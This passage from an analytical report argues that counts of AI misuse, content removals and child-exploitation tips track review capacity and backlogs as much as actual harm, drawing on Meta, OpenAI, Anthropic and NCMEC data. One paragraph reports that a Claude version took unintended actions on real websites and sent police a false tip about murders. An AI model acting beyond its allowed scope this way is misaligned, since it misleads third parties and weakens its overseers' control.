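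Kleiman and Beau Kilmer worked out the consequences in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). Kleiman lists two of them in his blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009): more enforcement capacity can reduce both offences and punishments, and a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect. In the example, if the company could suspend 600 accounts a month, the risk would rise to 60% and the 980 would stop. Suspensions would fall to 20 a month. The company could then return to its original staff, because the 20 remaining abusers would still be certain to lose access.

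Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, likewise find that several stable outcomes arise naturally when an authority chooses its resources in advance and can't adjust them later. A company that sets its review budget once a year is in roughly this position.

When deterrence weakens, harm rises while the detected fraction falls, so confirmed cases understate the increase. When deterrence recovers, confirmed cases may fall along with harm. In the example, suspensions drop from 100 to 20 after the company hires more people, which makes the reviewers look less productive. Comparing suspensions with capacity helps avoid this mistake, because a team that suspends 20 accounts and has time for 600 isn't overloaded.

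How well this argument applies to chatbots depends on what users know about the risk of a ban. Kleiman points out that a threat nobody perceives can't deter anyone, and that many offenders are impulsive and badly informed. Chatbot users can't see the review queue, and losing a free account matters little to them. Most of them probably wouldn't notice if the risk of a ban fell from 20% to 5%. An operation with thousands of accounts can detect such a drop by counting how many it loses each week.

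Kleiman's remedy is to concentrate enforcement on one area or type of offence until those offences become rare, then use the freed capacity elsewhere. This may well reduce total harm, but it makes the confirmed count harder to interpret in the meantime, because reviewers find more of the misuse they are concentrating on and less of everything else.

Cebrian and colleagues built a similar trade-off into their simulation of an AI supervisor. In it, a type of risk becomes rarer when the supervisor deals with reports about it and comes back when the supervisor doesn't. When the supervisor prioritized severe reports, security and alignment problems declined, but content moderation and user experience problems returned. Because ignored users also report less, complaints could become rarer while harm increased.

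### Capacity added after a surge

The amount of harm also affects how much effort goes into finding it. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would improve its detection of returning offenders and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to flag violent activity. If these changes work as intended, they alone will raise the company's count of violent misuse.

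In the minimal model with *a* = 0.12, the number of abusers doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 in the 12 weeks after reviewers reach their limit, while bans stay at 600 a week. Suppose the company then triples its review capacity to 1,800 bans a week. Reviewers can again ban 12% of abusers each week, so weekly bans jump from 600 to 1,200. On a chart of bans, misuse seems to double that week, even though its growth has slowed from 9% a week to 3%.

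Over the whole 12 weeks, though, the jump is correct, because bans and abusers have both doubled since reviewers were last keeping up. The growth appeared in the figures late and all at once, so comparing the new count with the previous week's greatly exaggerates it. Comparing the new count with the last one before saturation gives the right answer.

With an *a* of 0.20, the ban count can rise while abuse falls. Suppose that abuse has grown out of control, reaching 6,000 abusers, and the company doubles its capacity from 600 to 1,200. Bans double immediately, and the number of abusers starts to fall by 5% a week. After about 14 weeks there are 3,000 abusers, few enough for the original team to handle. The company would have published its highest ban counts while it was solving the problem, and critics could easily have cited them as evidence that the problem was getting worse.

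### Searching where harm was found before

An organisation with too few people also has to decide where to look. Predictive policing is the best-studied example. Police use software to choose where to patrol based on past crime records, and the crimes they find there are added to the records used for the next prediction.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) combined a national health survey with a simulated population of Oakland, California, to estimate where drug users lived, and compared the result with police records. Drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of it. Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a predictive policing company. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents,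 although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these extra crimes to the algorithm's data each day. The gap between its predictions for targeted areas and for other areas widened steadily, although actual drug use had not changed.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the process with an urn of balls, red for neighbourhood A and black for neighbourhood B. Every day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood it represents. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, about 52% of the balls added at first will be black.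 The officer then patrols B slightly more often and finds more crime there, which adds still more black balls. In the long run, the officer patrols only B.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn settles on a random mixture that depends on the balls it started with, so police records can show a large difference between the two neighbourhoods.

Reports from residents weaken this effect because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reports and the officer's own finds count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the black neighbourhood about 54% of patrols in the long run, when its share of crime is 52%. That error is much smaller than if the neighbourhood received 100% of patrols. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. When Ensign and colleagues simulated the PredPol algorithm itself, it remained prone to runaway feedback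 even with many reported crimes.

A field trial in Los Angeles gives some reason to doubt that the simulations describe ordinary practice. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared days when patrols followed an algorithm's map of 20 small target areas with days when they followed a human analyst's. The algorithm's areas had about twice as many arrests as the analyst's, but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same or lower. Arrests across whole police divisions did not rise, and the shares of Black and Latino people among those arrested did not differ significantly.

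The algorithm in the trial used burglaries and car crimes reported to the police, while Lum and Isaac had used drug offences that police mostly discover themselves. In the trial, an arrest therefore could not directly influence the next day's map. The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may have had biases of their own, and Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm. The trial still suggests that the source of the data matters more than whether an algorithm is used, and Brantingham and colleagues expect worse results if a system relies on arrests.

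An AI company creates a similar loop if it searches hardest for the kinds of misuse it has already confirmed, or trains its next classifier mainly on confirmed cases. Familiar scams would then make up a growing share of its statistics while unfamiliar ones went unnoticed. Complaints from victims and tips from outside researchers can partly correct this, as residents' reports do for the police.

Ensign and colleagues propose giving each discovered incident less weight the more effort went into searching its area. Suppose reviewers spend 900 hours a month on scams and confirm 450 cases, then spend 100 hours on harassment and confirm 50. Judging by the raw counts, scams seem nine times as common as harassment, but reviewers found one case every two hours in both categories.

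The correction assumes that the number of cases found rises in proportion to the hours spent reviewing. If reviewers find the obvious cases first and fewer cases in later hours, the correction underestimates misuse in the category that got the most attention. Like the earlier correction for unread flags, it also fails for categories that nobody reviews. A company would have to keep some reviewers on every category, including those where it expects to find little misuse.

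### AI on both sides of the queue

AI can increase review capacity by reading flags, but it can also generate more flags, which use up that capacity. A person with a language model can write hundreds of plausible abuse reports in the time it used to take to write one.

False reports can lower the confirmed count, while growth in use may leave it unchanged. In the earlier monthly example, reviewers read 4,000 flags and confirmed 800 cases both before and after use quadrupled. Suppose instead that use stays the same but 12,000 false machine-written reports arrive. Reviewers who choose at random now read a quarter of the 16,000 items and confirm only 200 cases. Misuse appears to have fallen by three quarters, although only the number of false reports has changed.

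A flood of reports can also protect abusers. In the minimal model, if misuse spreads by copying, it grows faster when bans fall to a quarter of their old level. An abuser with many accounts therefore has a motive to send false reports. Anthropic describes a related tactic, in which a reseller tried to hide traffic by mixing it with unrelated customer requests. A fee for each report, like the one Takáts suggested for banks, would discourage floods, but it would also discourage victims from reporting.

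An AI reviewer could read all 16,000 items. If it recognised 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirmed 1% of the rest, it would confirm 720 real cases and 152 false ones, for a total of 872. The true number is 800, so the company would go from understating flagged harm by three quarters to overstating it by 9%. If another 100,000 worthless reports arrived, the same reviewer would add 1,000 false cases, and the confirmed count would more than double without any change in misuse.

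Human reviewers could check the cases that the AI confirms, since 872 is well within their limit of 4,000. That would remove most of the false cases, but not recover the 80 harmful items that the AI dismissed. To estimate how many it misses, some reviewers would have to read a random sample of what it rejected. If the AI reviewer is built on the same model as the classifier that raises the flags, the two may also miss the same kinds of harm, and people would then need to sample conversations that neither picked out.

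## Evidence from platforms and AI companies

If a shortage of reviewers holds down the number of confirmed cases, taking reviewers away should lower it further, regardless of whether the amount of harm changes. Facebook tested this by accident in March 2020, when it sent its content reviewers home because of COVID-19 and relied more on software.

### Facebook without its reviewers

Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president for integrity, acknowledged in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that with fewer reviewers the company had acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury. The numbers come from the accompanying data sheet, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020).

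| Items acted on | Jul–Sep 2019 | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 2.5 million | 5 million | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 846,000 | 897,000 | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 756,000 | 686,000 | 1 million | 479,000 |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 7 million | 5.7 million | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |

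Facebook's action on self-injury content fell by 46% between the last two quarters. Anyone who treated that count as a measure of harm would have concluded that harm fell sharply in the first months of the pandemic.

An even larger fall, from 5 million to 1.7 million, came before this one and weakens the example. The reviewers didn't leave until March, and even if Facebook had taken no action that month, two months at the previous quarter's pace would have produced about 3.3 million actions, twice the real figure. Something other than the reviewer shortage must explain most of the earlier fall, and it may still have been lowering the count in the spring. Instagram is better evidence because its count was rising until the reviewers left and then dropped by 79%.

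We can't check whether the counts fell in proportion to review capacity. When a reporter on a press call asked how much human review had shrunk, Rosen had no exact numbers but said that most reviewers were back online, working from home, according to Facebook's transcript (2020). But reviewers couldn't handle the most graphic material at home, and only a small number had returned to an office. So the capacity to review self-injury content had probably fallen much further than the number of reviewers at work.

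Facebook had also begun to rank posts by severity so that reviewers saw the worst ones first. If the ranking worked, the posts that nobody reviewed were milder than the rest, and the company missed a smaller share of the serious harm than the counts suggest.

A prevalence estimate could have shown whether the harm itself had changed. For suicide and self-injury, Facebook published only an upper limit of 0.05% of views, and the true figure could have doubled or halved below that limit without anyone outside the company noticing. Facebook normally published estimates for adult nudity and violent content, but it couldn't calculate them that quarter because it had prioritized removing content over measuring it. People have to label the sample behind such an estimate, and a company short of reviewers may drop that work first. Facebook also couldn't always offer appeals, so the number of appeals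 fell, leaving less information about wrongful removals.

Hate-speech removals relied more on software and more than doubled. Rosen attributed the rise to automation in several languages. A French reporter asked whether there had also been more hate, as campaign groups in France were saying. Rosen repeated that automation was the cause and said the company was still working on an estimate of hate speech prevalence.

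The published figures fit this explanation fairly well. Software found 88.8% of the hate speech before any user reported it in the first quarter, and 94.5% in the second. Users were therefore first to report about 1.1 million items in the first quarter and 1.2 million in the second, so nearly all the growth came from software. These figures don't rule out a rise in hate speech, because better software catches posts before users report them, and with so few reviewers, many user reports may have gone unread.

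Software couldn't fully replace human reviewers even for hate speech. Rosen explained on the call that reviewers' decisions train the automated systems, which have to keep up with new slang and tricks. A longer shortage of reviewers would probably have lowered the software's recall as well.

### Meta's decision to enforce less

A company can also lower its counts on purpose. In January 2025, Meta stopped searching proactively for all but the most serious violations and rewrote its hate-speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million in the last quarter under the old approach to 366 million in the next. Removals of hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018 and 85% below spring 2020. Enforcement against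 hateful content and dangerous organisations was still falling in the second quarter, according to Social Media Today.

Over the same period, Meta found prevalence largely unchanged in most categories. Bullying and harassment, for example, rose only from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. So the counts fell mainly because Meta was removing less, and a reader who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the problem had shrunk substantially.

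The abandoned enforcement may still have been useful. Under the new rules, some posts that used to count as hateful no longer do, which lowers both removals and any later prevalence estimate. Prevalence also measures views rather than posts, so a threat that only its target reads barely affects it.

Meta presented the change as a success because wrongful removals in the United States had fallen by about half. But a company that removes half as much content will make about half as many mistakes even if its judgement stays the same. Accuracy depends on the share of removals that are correct, which Meta first published globally for the third quarter of 2025. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts that share at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Without a comparable figure from before the change, we can't tell whether accuracy improved.

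The phrase "largely unchanged" also obscures a large change in one category, violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table follows that category through Meta's later reports.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | higher again | changes made to reduce mistakes |
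| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely better training and workflows for reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

The measured share roughly tripled in eighteen months. Part of the increase was real. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledges that the company's efforts to reduce mistakes had let more violent content through. Another part came from the people labelling the samples, and the reports don't show how much each contributed.

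Retraining reviewers can change a prevalence estimate even when what users see stays the same. Adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to training and workflow changes that affected how reviewers labelled the samples. If nothing else changed, the earlier labels had missed about a third of the violations. The same thing happened with violent content on Facebook the year before, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

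Meta's latest report, for the first half of 2026, again describes prevalence as consistent in most areas. The exceptions were the rise in violent content, which also occurred on Instagram, and a fall in adult nudity on Facebook, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had announced in March that AI would also help measure prevalence and that the next reports would reflect this. Switching to a new labeller, whether a person or a model, can shift the estimate, so comparisons across that change need some care.

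An outside study conflicts with Meta's account. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined almost eight million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress before and after the change and found that abuse had tripled. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, the comments concerned 100 members of the House, half from each party, and threats of violence rose from 1,800 in the six months before the change to 7,600 in the six months after. CCDH classified the comments with OpenAI's language models, which a manual check found to be about 79% accurate. Meta disputes the conclusions and points to its own reports, which show no rise in hateful conduct across 2025, according to Particle News' *Meta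 moderation rollback linked to surge in threats against US lawmakers*.

Classification errors probably don't explain the rise. Even if 21% of all the comments labelled as threats were harmless, and all of those came from the later period, about 5,600 later threats would remain, three times the earlier number. A better objection is that the later period was the start of a new presidency, when people may have been angrier with their representatives and written to them more. Meta and CCDH could both be right about their own numbers, since a few thousand threats to politicians would not visibly change an average over everything people see on Facebook.

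### OpenAI's child-safety reports

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose 79-fold, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The number of images and other pieces of content in those reports rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). The average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 and about one in 2025, so the way OpenAI grouped content accounts for a factor of more than three in the increase in reports. Meta's grouping changed in the opposite direction in 2024. If users share the same viral image 100 times in a day, Meta now sends one report instead of 100.

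That leaves a 23-fold rise to explain. In the Ars Technica story, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila says that the company invested towards the end of 2024 in its capacity "to review and action reports", and that new ways to upload images and the growing popularity of its products also contributed. More capacity would raise the count without any increase in abuse only if reviewers had been falling behind. Raila describes the investment as a way to keep pace with growth and doesn't mention a backlog. Image uploads, by contrast, create new opportunities for abuse as well as new material to detect.

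According to the same story, ChatGPT had four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier. If the number of users also grew about fourfold between the two reporting periods, reported content per user rose nearly sixfold.

A backlog in early 2024 could reverse that conclusion. If reviewers then had time for only a random tenth of the flags, but read all of them by 2025, the 3,252 pieces would have represented about 32,500, and the amount per user would have fallen by more than 40%. Still assuming full review by 2025, the amount per user would have fallen if reviewers had read less than about 17% of the flags in early 2024. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's reviewers were that far behind, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing the share reviewed, so even the direction of the trend per user is uncertain.

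Growth has since slowed. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026, about 69% more than a year earlier. A one-off increase in review capacity would produce a sudden jump followed by slower growth, but so would the introduction of image uploads.

### Anthropic's bans and investigations

Anthropic's counts of banned accounts now cover two years.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
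|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans fell by 37% in early 2025, and the company gives no reason. Software probably makes most of these decisions, so a shortage of reviewers is an unlikely explanation. Misuse may have fallen, but a better filter against fake accounts at sign-up or a classifier that missed more misuse would also have reduced the count. Meanwhile, the company reported 613 pieces of child abuse material to NCMEC, up from 421. The two figures could be used to support opposite conclusions about whether misuse of Claude was rising or falling.

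The jump to 11.4 million banned accounts is also unexplained. Anthropic already listed its terms of service and regional rules as grounds for bans in the second half of 2025, when it banned only 1.45 million accounts, so adding them can't account for the jump. But the company may have started to enforce some of these rules much more strictly.

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled as bans soared, which suggests that the extra bans included more mistakes, although it could also mean that the company had become more generous with appeals. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate that appeals succeeded, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes. The true number is probably lower, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but probably higher than the 42,000 successful appeals, because some innocent users won't have bothered.

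Appeals also take up review time. They rose from about 280 a day in late 2025 to 2,200 a day in early 2026. If the same people decide appeals and read flags, automated enforcement can use up the reviewer time it was supposed to save.

Manual investigations produce much smaller numbers. In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study compared each user's activity against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and found that 560 of the accounts had used Claude to help write malware and 54 had used it to help them move between machines inside a network they had broken into. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025, so the study covers roughly one ban in 2,600. An OpenAI threat report covers about ten cases.

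These studies show what abusers do, which a total of 11.4 million can't show. But the number of cases they include depends on how many investigators a company employs and how much it chooses to publish. Cases also vary in size. The campaigns to copy Claude used about 24,000 accounts but would count as only three cases in a threat report, one for each company that Anthropic accused.

The cyber study also reports that the share of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Attackers may well have become more dangerous, but triage could produce the same figures. Suppose investigators looked at 400 accounts in each half-year. In the first, these were all the suspicious accounts, and 132 of them were medium risk or higher. If the pool then grew by 70% with the same mix of risk levels, 224 accounts would be medium risk or higher.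 Investigators who took the riskiest first would study all 224 and only 176 low-risk accounts, so the share would be 56%. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many accounts looked suspicious and how Anthropic chose the 832 it studied.

### Flags and backlogs that companies don't report

Anthropic lists bans, appeals and reports to NCMEC on its Transparency Hub. OpenAI's public page on trust and transparency lists reports to NCMEC and government requests for data. Neither page gives the number of flags, the share reviewed, or the size of the backlog. Meta publishes more than either company, including prevalence and precision, but its summary reports also omit those three figures.

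Without them, an outsider can't tell whether a flat or rising count reflects the level of misuse or the size of the review backlog, and can't estimate how many more cases are among the unread flags.

The size of a review backlog could mislead on its own. According to Engadget, Meta uses language models to remove posts from the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rules, which shortens the backlog without anyone reading those posts. A company that does this would also need to publish how many items its software dismisses and how often it is wrong.

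According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, European law requires the company to publish how many notices it receives from users and official "trusted flaggers", and the median time it takes to act. These notices are flags in the sense used here. For moderation that OpenAI starts itself, however, the data cover only the actions it took, so they omit classifier flags that led to no action, including any that nobody read. The same data can also overstate misuse, because OpenAI counts each action separately when it takes several against one piece of content, and it records warnings as suspensions.

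A company can report a short median time to act and still have a large backlog. If it handles 60 of 100 notices within an hour and never gets to the other 40, its median is under an hour. OpenAI's figures can also mislead because, for a broad category of harm, it takes the median of the subcategory medians without accounting for how many notices each subcategory contains. If two subcategories had ten notices each and a median of one hour, and a third had 1,000 notices and a median of 200 hours, the published figure for the category would be one hour.

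CCDH tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025. Posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, its researchers got ChatGPT to produce harmful answers about suicide and eating disorders and reported the 20 worst. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* says that after two weeks the company had sent one reply, which didn't identify the report it concerned. This is weak evidence of overload. All 20 reports came from one account, so OpenAI may have treated them as one complaint, and staff may have read reports that they didn't answer. But a teenager who gets no reply may not report harmful content the next time, so the company would receive fewer reports.

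Jodel, a much smaller company that runs a social media app, shows that fuller disclosure is possible. Its transparency report *July 2025* (2026) covers Saudi Arabia for the second half of 2025. It lists 675,077 user reports of discrimination and violence, 475,876 enforcement actions and an average resolution time of 31 minutes. Dividing actions by reports gives about 70%, but this only roughly indicates the hit rate because several users may report the same post. The figures exclude the work of Jodel's automated systems and the size of any backlog. Even so, readers can see whether reports are growing faster than actions, which they can't do with Anthropic's or OpenAI's totals.

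In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites, while the company was testing the model or using it internally. In July, one version had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident, according to Fortune and The Business Times. A count of such incidents published in August would not have included the false tip.

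The police had marked the tip as spam, so they hadn't recognised it as a harm event either. The two months include both the time Anthropic took to find the action and the time it took to tell anyone. A backlog is only one possible cause of the delay. The monitoring may never have raised a flag, or staff may have found the problem early and spent weeks investigating. The dates of the action, the flag, the review and the disclosure would show what caused the delay.

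## Evidence from tip lines and registries that receive too many reports

A company that can't keep up with what its classifier flags can raise the threshold, but a tip line has to take whatever companies and the public send it. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. All but about 170,000 came from companies, and five companies sent more than 75% of the total. A single large company can therefore shift the total by changing how it files reports.

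### A million mistaken reports linked to AI

NCMEC started tracking reports linked to generative AI in 2023, when it received 4,700. According to an early version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the number rose to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and contained nothing that police could act on. Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before training AI models on them, and reported anything that seemed to match known abuse material. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that people later checked the 1,098,047 reports and confirmed only 4,376, or 0.4%. The company retracted the rest.

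Even those 4,376 reports concerned pictures that somebody had put on the web and that Amazon removed before training. They were not harm events in the sense used here, because nobody had misused an AI system.

Amazon deliberately made its scan over-inclusive, according to a spokesperson quoted in Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. That makes sense for cleaning training data, because the company loses almost nothing by discarding a harmless picture. But Amazon also reported everything the scan flagged, which left NCMEC to deal with the false alarms. A fee for each report, which Takáts suggested for banks, would have given Amazon a reason to check the results before reporting them.

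The reports misled the public for months. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Its headline was about AI-generated images flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill later cited the article. In January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn, who studies the tip line at Stanford, partly blames the reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it for AI-made images, for prompts that ask for such images, and for old images that turn up in training data.

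In a later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the total for 2025 is "more than 400,000", with no explanation for the change.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
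| Users altering or otherwise processing an abuse file with AI, without a prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other uses of AI, such as abusive chats | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 200,000+ |

The four categories that describe what users did add up to about 185,000 reports. Some of the unclear reports probably belong with them, so between 185,000 and 385,000 reports concerned misuse of AI. The original figure of 1.5 million was four to eight times that number.

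The growth rate depends on how one counts Amazon's reports. The original totals imply that AI-related reports rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the revised total implies a sixfold rise. A fair comparison has to exclude Amazon from both years because, according to Pfefferkorn, its AI division had already filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If the 2024 total includes all of these, reports from everyone else rose elevenfold, from about 36,000 to roughly 400,000.

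Companies failed to label most of the AI-generated material they did send. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified 158,000. Even the staff's figure is probably too low, because NCMEC can't open every file. Since a 2016 court ruling, it has not opened files meant for American police unless someone at the company had viewed them first.

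Amazon and other companies have since changed how they report. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, NCMEC wrote that all eight companies involved in a Senate inquiry that began in April 2026 had significantly improved their reports after it started. If Amazon stops sending a million false alarms a year, the CyberTipline's total could fall by about 5% even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

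### What happened when reporting became compulsory

American law used to require platforms to report child abuse images they knew about, but not child sex trafficking. The REPORT Act, signed in May 2024, extended the duty to trafficking and to online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. Platforms sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year under the law.

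In *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026), Shehan, an NCMEC vice president, attributes the increase to the law and tells senators that the center is starting to see a more realistic picture of how much trafficking happens online. If the amount of trafficking didn't change, the 2023 count was 8% of what platforms would have reported under the new rules.

A comparison of the first and second halves of 2024 supports this explanation. Trafficking reports increased in 31 of the 32 countries and territories with enough reports to compare, according to the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*. A crime is unlikely to surge almost everywhere in the same six months, but a change in American law affects every country where people use American platforms.

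The changes varied widely by country, though. Reports rose by 22% in the United States and by 1,186% in the Philippines, and fell by a third in South Korea. Some of this variation may reflect which platforms people use in each country and how soon those platforms started to report, so the fifty-fold gap between the Philippines and the United States can't be taken as the difference in how fast trafficking grew.

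The law may also have produced weaker reports. Interviews at Stanford before the law passed had found that platforms, like the banks in Takáts's model, already thought it safer to report too much than too little. The 105,877 reports can therefore include more mistakes than the 8,480 did and still give a better idea of the scale of the problem.

The law also does not require platforms to look for trafficking. They have to report only what they become aware of, so the number of reports could jump again if a large platform introduced a new classifier.

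Some of the growth in reported exploitation may still reflect a real increase in exploitation. More than 5,700 reports came directly from victims in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024, and the REPORT Act put no new duty on victims. But these reports cover every kind of exploitation, and victims may have become more willing to come forward or more aware of the tip line.

### How many tips the police can investigate

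The number of reports overstates the number of offenders even when the reports are correct. Several reports can concern the same person, and the same material is often reported more than once. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. People also share illegal images out of outrage or as jokes, and platforms have to report those too. The number of investigations understates the number of offenders, because police can investigate only some of the tips they receive, and much abuse never leads to a tip.

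Many tips about suspects in the United States go to 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people who worked with the tip line, including police officers, prosecutors and platform staff. One task force detective might be responsible for 2,000 tips a year, or about one per working hour. Finding out which police force should handle a tip could take several subpoenas. Estimates of the share of tips that led to an arrest ranged from 5% to 7.6%.

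The load on these task forces seems to have grown since then, even though the CyberTipline's total has shrunk. The total fell 41%, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 21.3 million in 2025, partly because Meta started combining reports about the same viral image. But the task forces received 908,762 tips in 2023, and in 2025 NCMEC traced 1.9 million to specific states. The two figures may not cover quite the same tips, but local police may well have had twice as many to deal with in 2025.

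Indiana's task force received 29,635 tips in 2025, 38% more than the year before, according to Dubois County Free Press' *As online child exploitation tips climb, Indiana governor calls for tougher controls* (2026). It conducted 3,164 investigations and made 499 arrests, or about one investigation for every nine tips and one arrest for every 59. Officers may have read all of the tips, since reading one takes much less time than investigating it.

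About 16% of the investigations led to an arrest. If 16% of all tips had led to an arrest, Indiana would have made almost 4,700 arrests. That figure is almost certainly too high, because many tips are duplicates and police try to investigate the most promising ones first.

How much too high the estimate is depends on how well the police can tell which tips are promising, and Grossman and colleagues found that they often can't. Two tips that each report a single uploaded image can look the same, even though one leads nowhere and the other uncovers ongoing abuse. One officer said that many big cases came from single-file tips with the lowest priority rating. A tip about a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. The worse the police are at ranking tips, the more reasonable it is to scale up. However, officers remember surprising cases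 better than the many tips that led nowhere.

Capacity has grown much more slowly than the number of tips. Indiana's task force grew 11%, from 470 to 520 officers, between January 2025 and February 2026, according to 95.3 MNC's *ISP grows ICAC Task Force to over 500 officers to protect kids* (2026), but tips per officer still rose by about a quarter. Georgia's task force found 180 tips a month taxing in 2013 and now gets more than 32,000 a year, about fifteen times as many. Investigations that used to be routine there often no longer happen, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Protecting Children in the Digital Age*.

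Nationally, the task forces helped conduct about 203,000 investigations in the 2024 fiscal year and arrested more than 12,600 people, according to *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program* from OJJDP, the Justice Department office that funds them. Their federal funding fell slightly that year, from $40.8 million to $39.9 million. Even if every investigation had started with a tip, the task forces would have investigated fewer than a quarter as many tips as they had received in 2023. But only 6% of these investigations led to an arrest, compared with 16% in Indiana, so task forces may define "investigation" differently. Comparing states, or treating any of these ratios as the precise share of tips reviewed, would be risky.

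Adding detectives alone might not raise the number of arrests very quickly. One task force officer told Grossman and colleagues that ten more like him would still need people to carry out searches, interview suspects and examine devices. It could take six months to identify the victims in a case. An estimate of review capacity based on the number of detectives would therefore be wrong if the forensic laboratory was the bottleneck.

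Tips that platforms report automatically take police more work to investigate. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that police need a warrant to open a reported file unless the platform had viewed it first, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. Reporting matches automatically saves a platform's reviewers time, but an officer may have to get a warrant for a file that turns out to be a widely shared joke. Automation can therefore increase the number of tips while reducing the number police can investigate.

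Delays also led to lost evidence, because platforms at the time had to keep reported material for only 90 days. Police who returned to a tip after handling more urgent cases often found that the platform had deleted the material. Such tips still counted toward NCMEC's total but could no longer lead to a case.

British police are also overloaded, and this affects what happens to suspects. The National Crime Agency referred 12,469 cases of online child sexual abuse to police forces in 2023 and 20,704 in 2024. Inspectors found that some investigators had as many as 54 active cases and that examining a suspect's devices could take up to two years, according to Police Professional's *Forces struggling to keep pace with rising online child sexual abuse* (2026).

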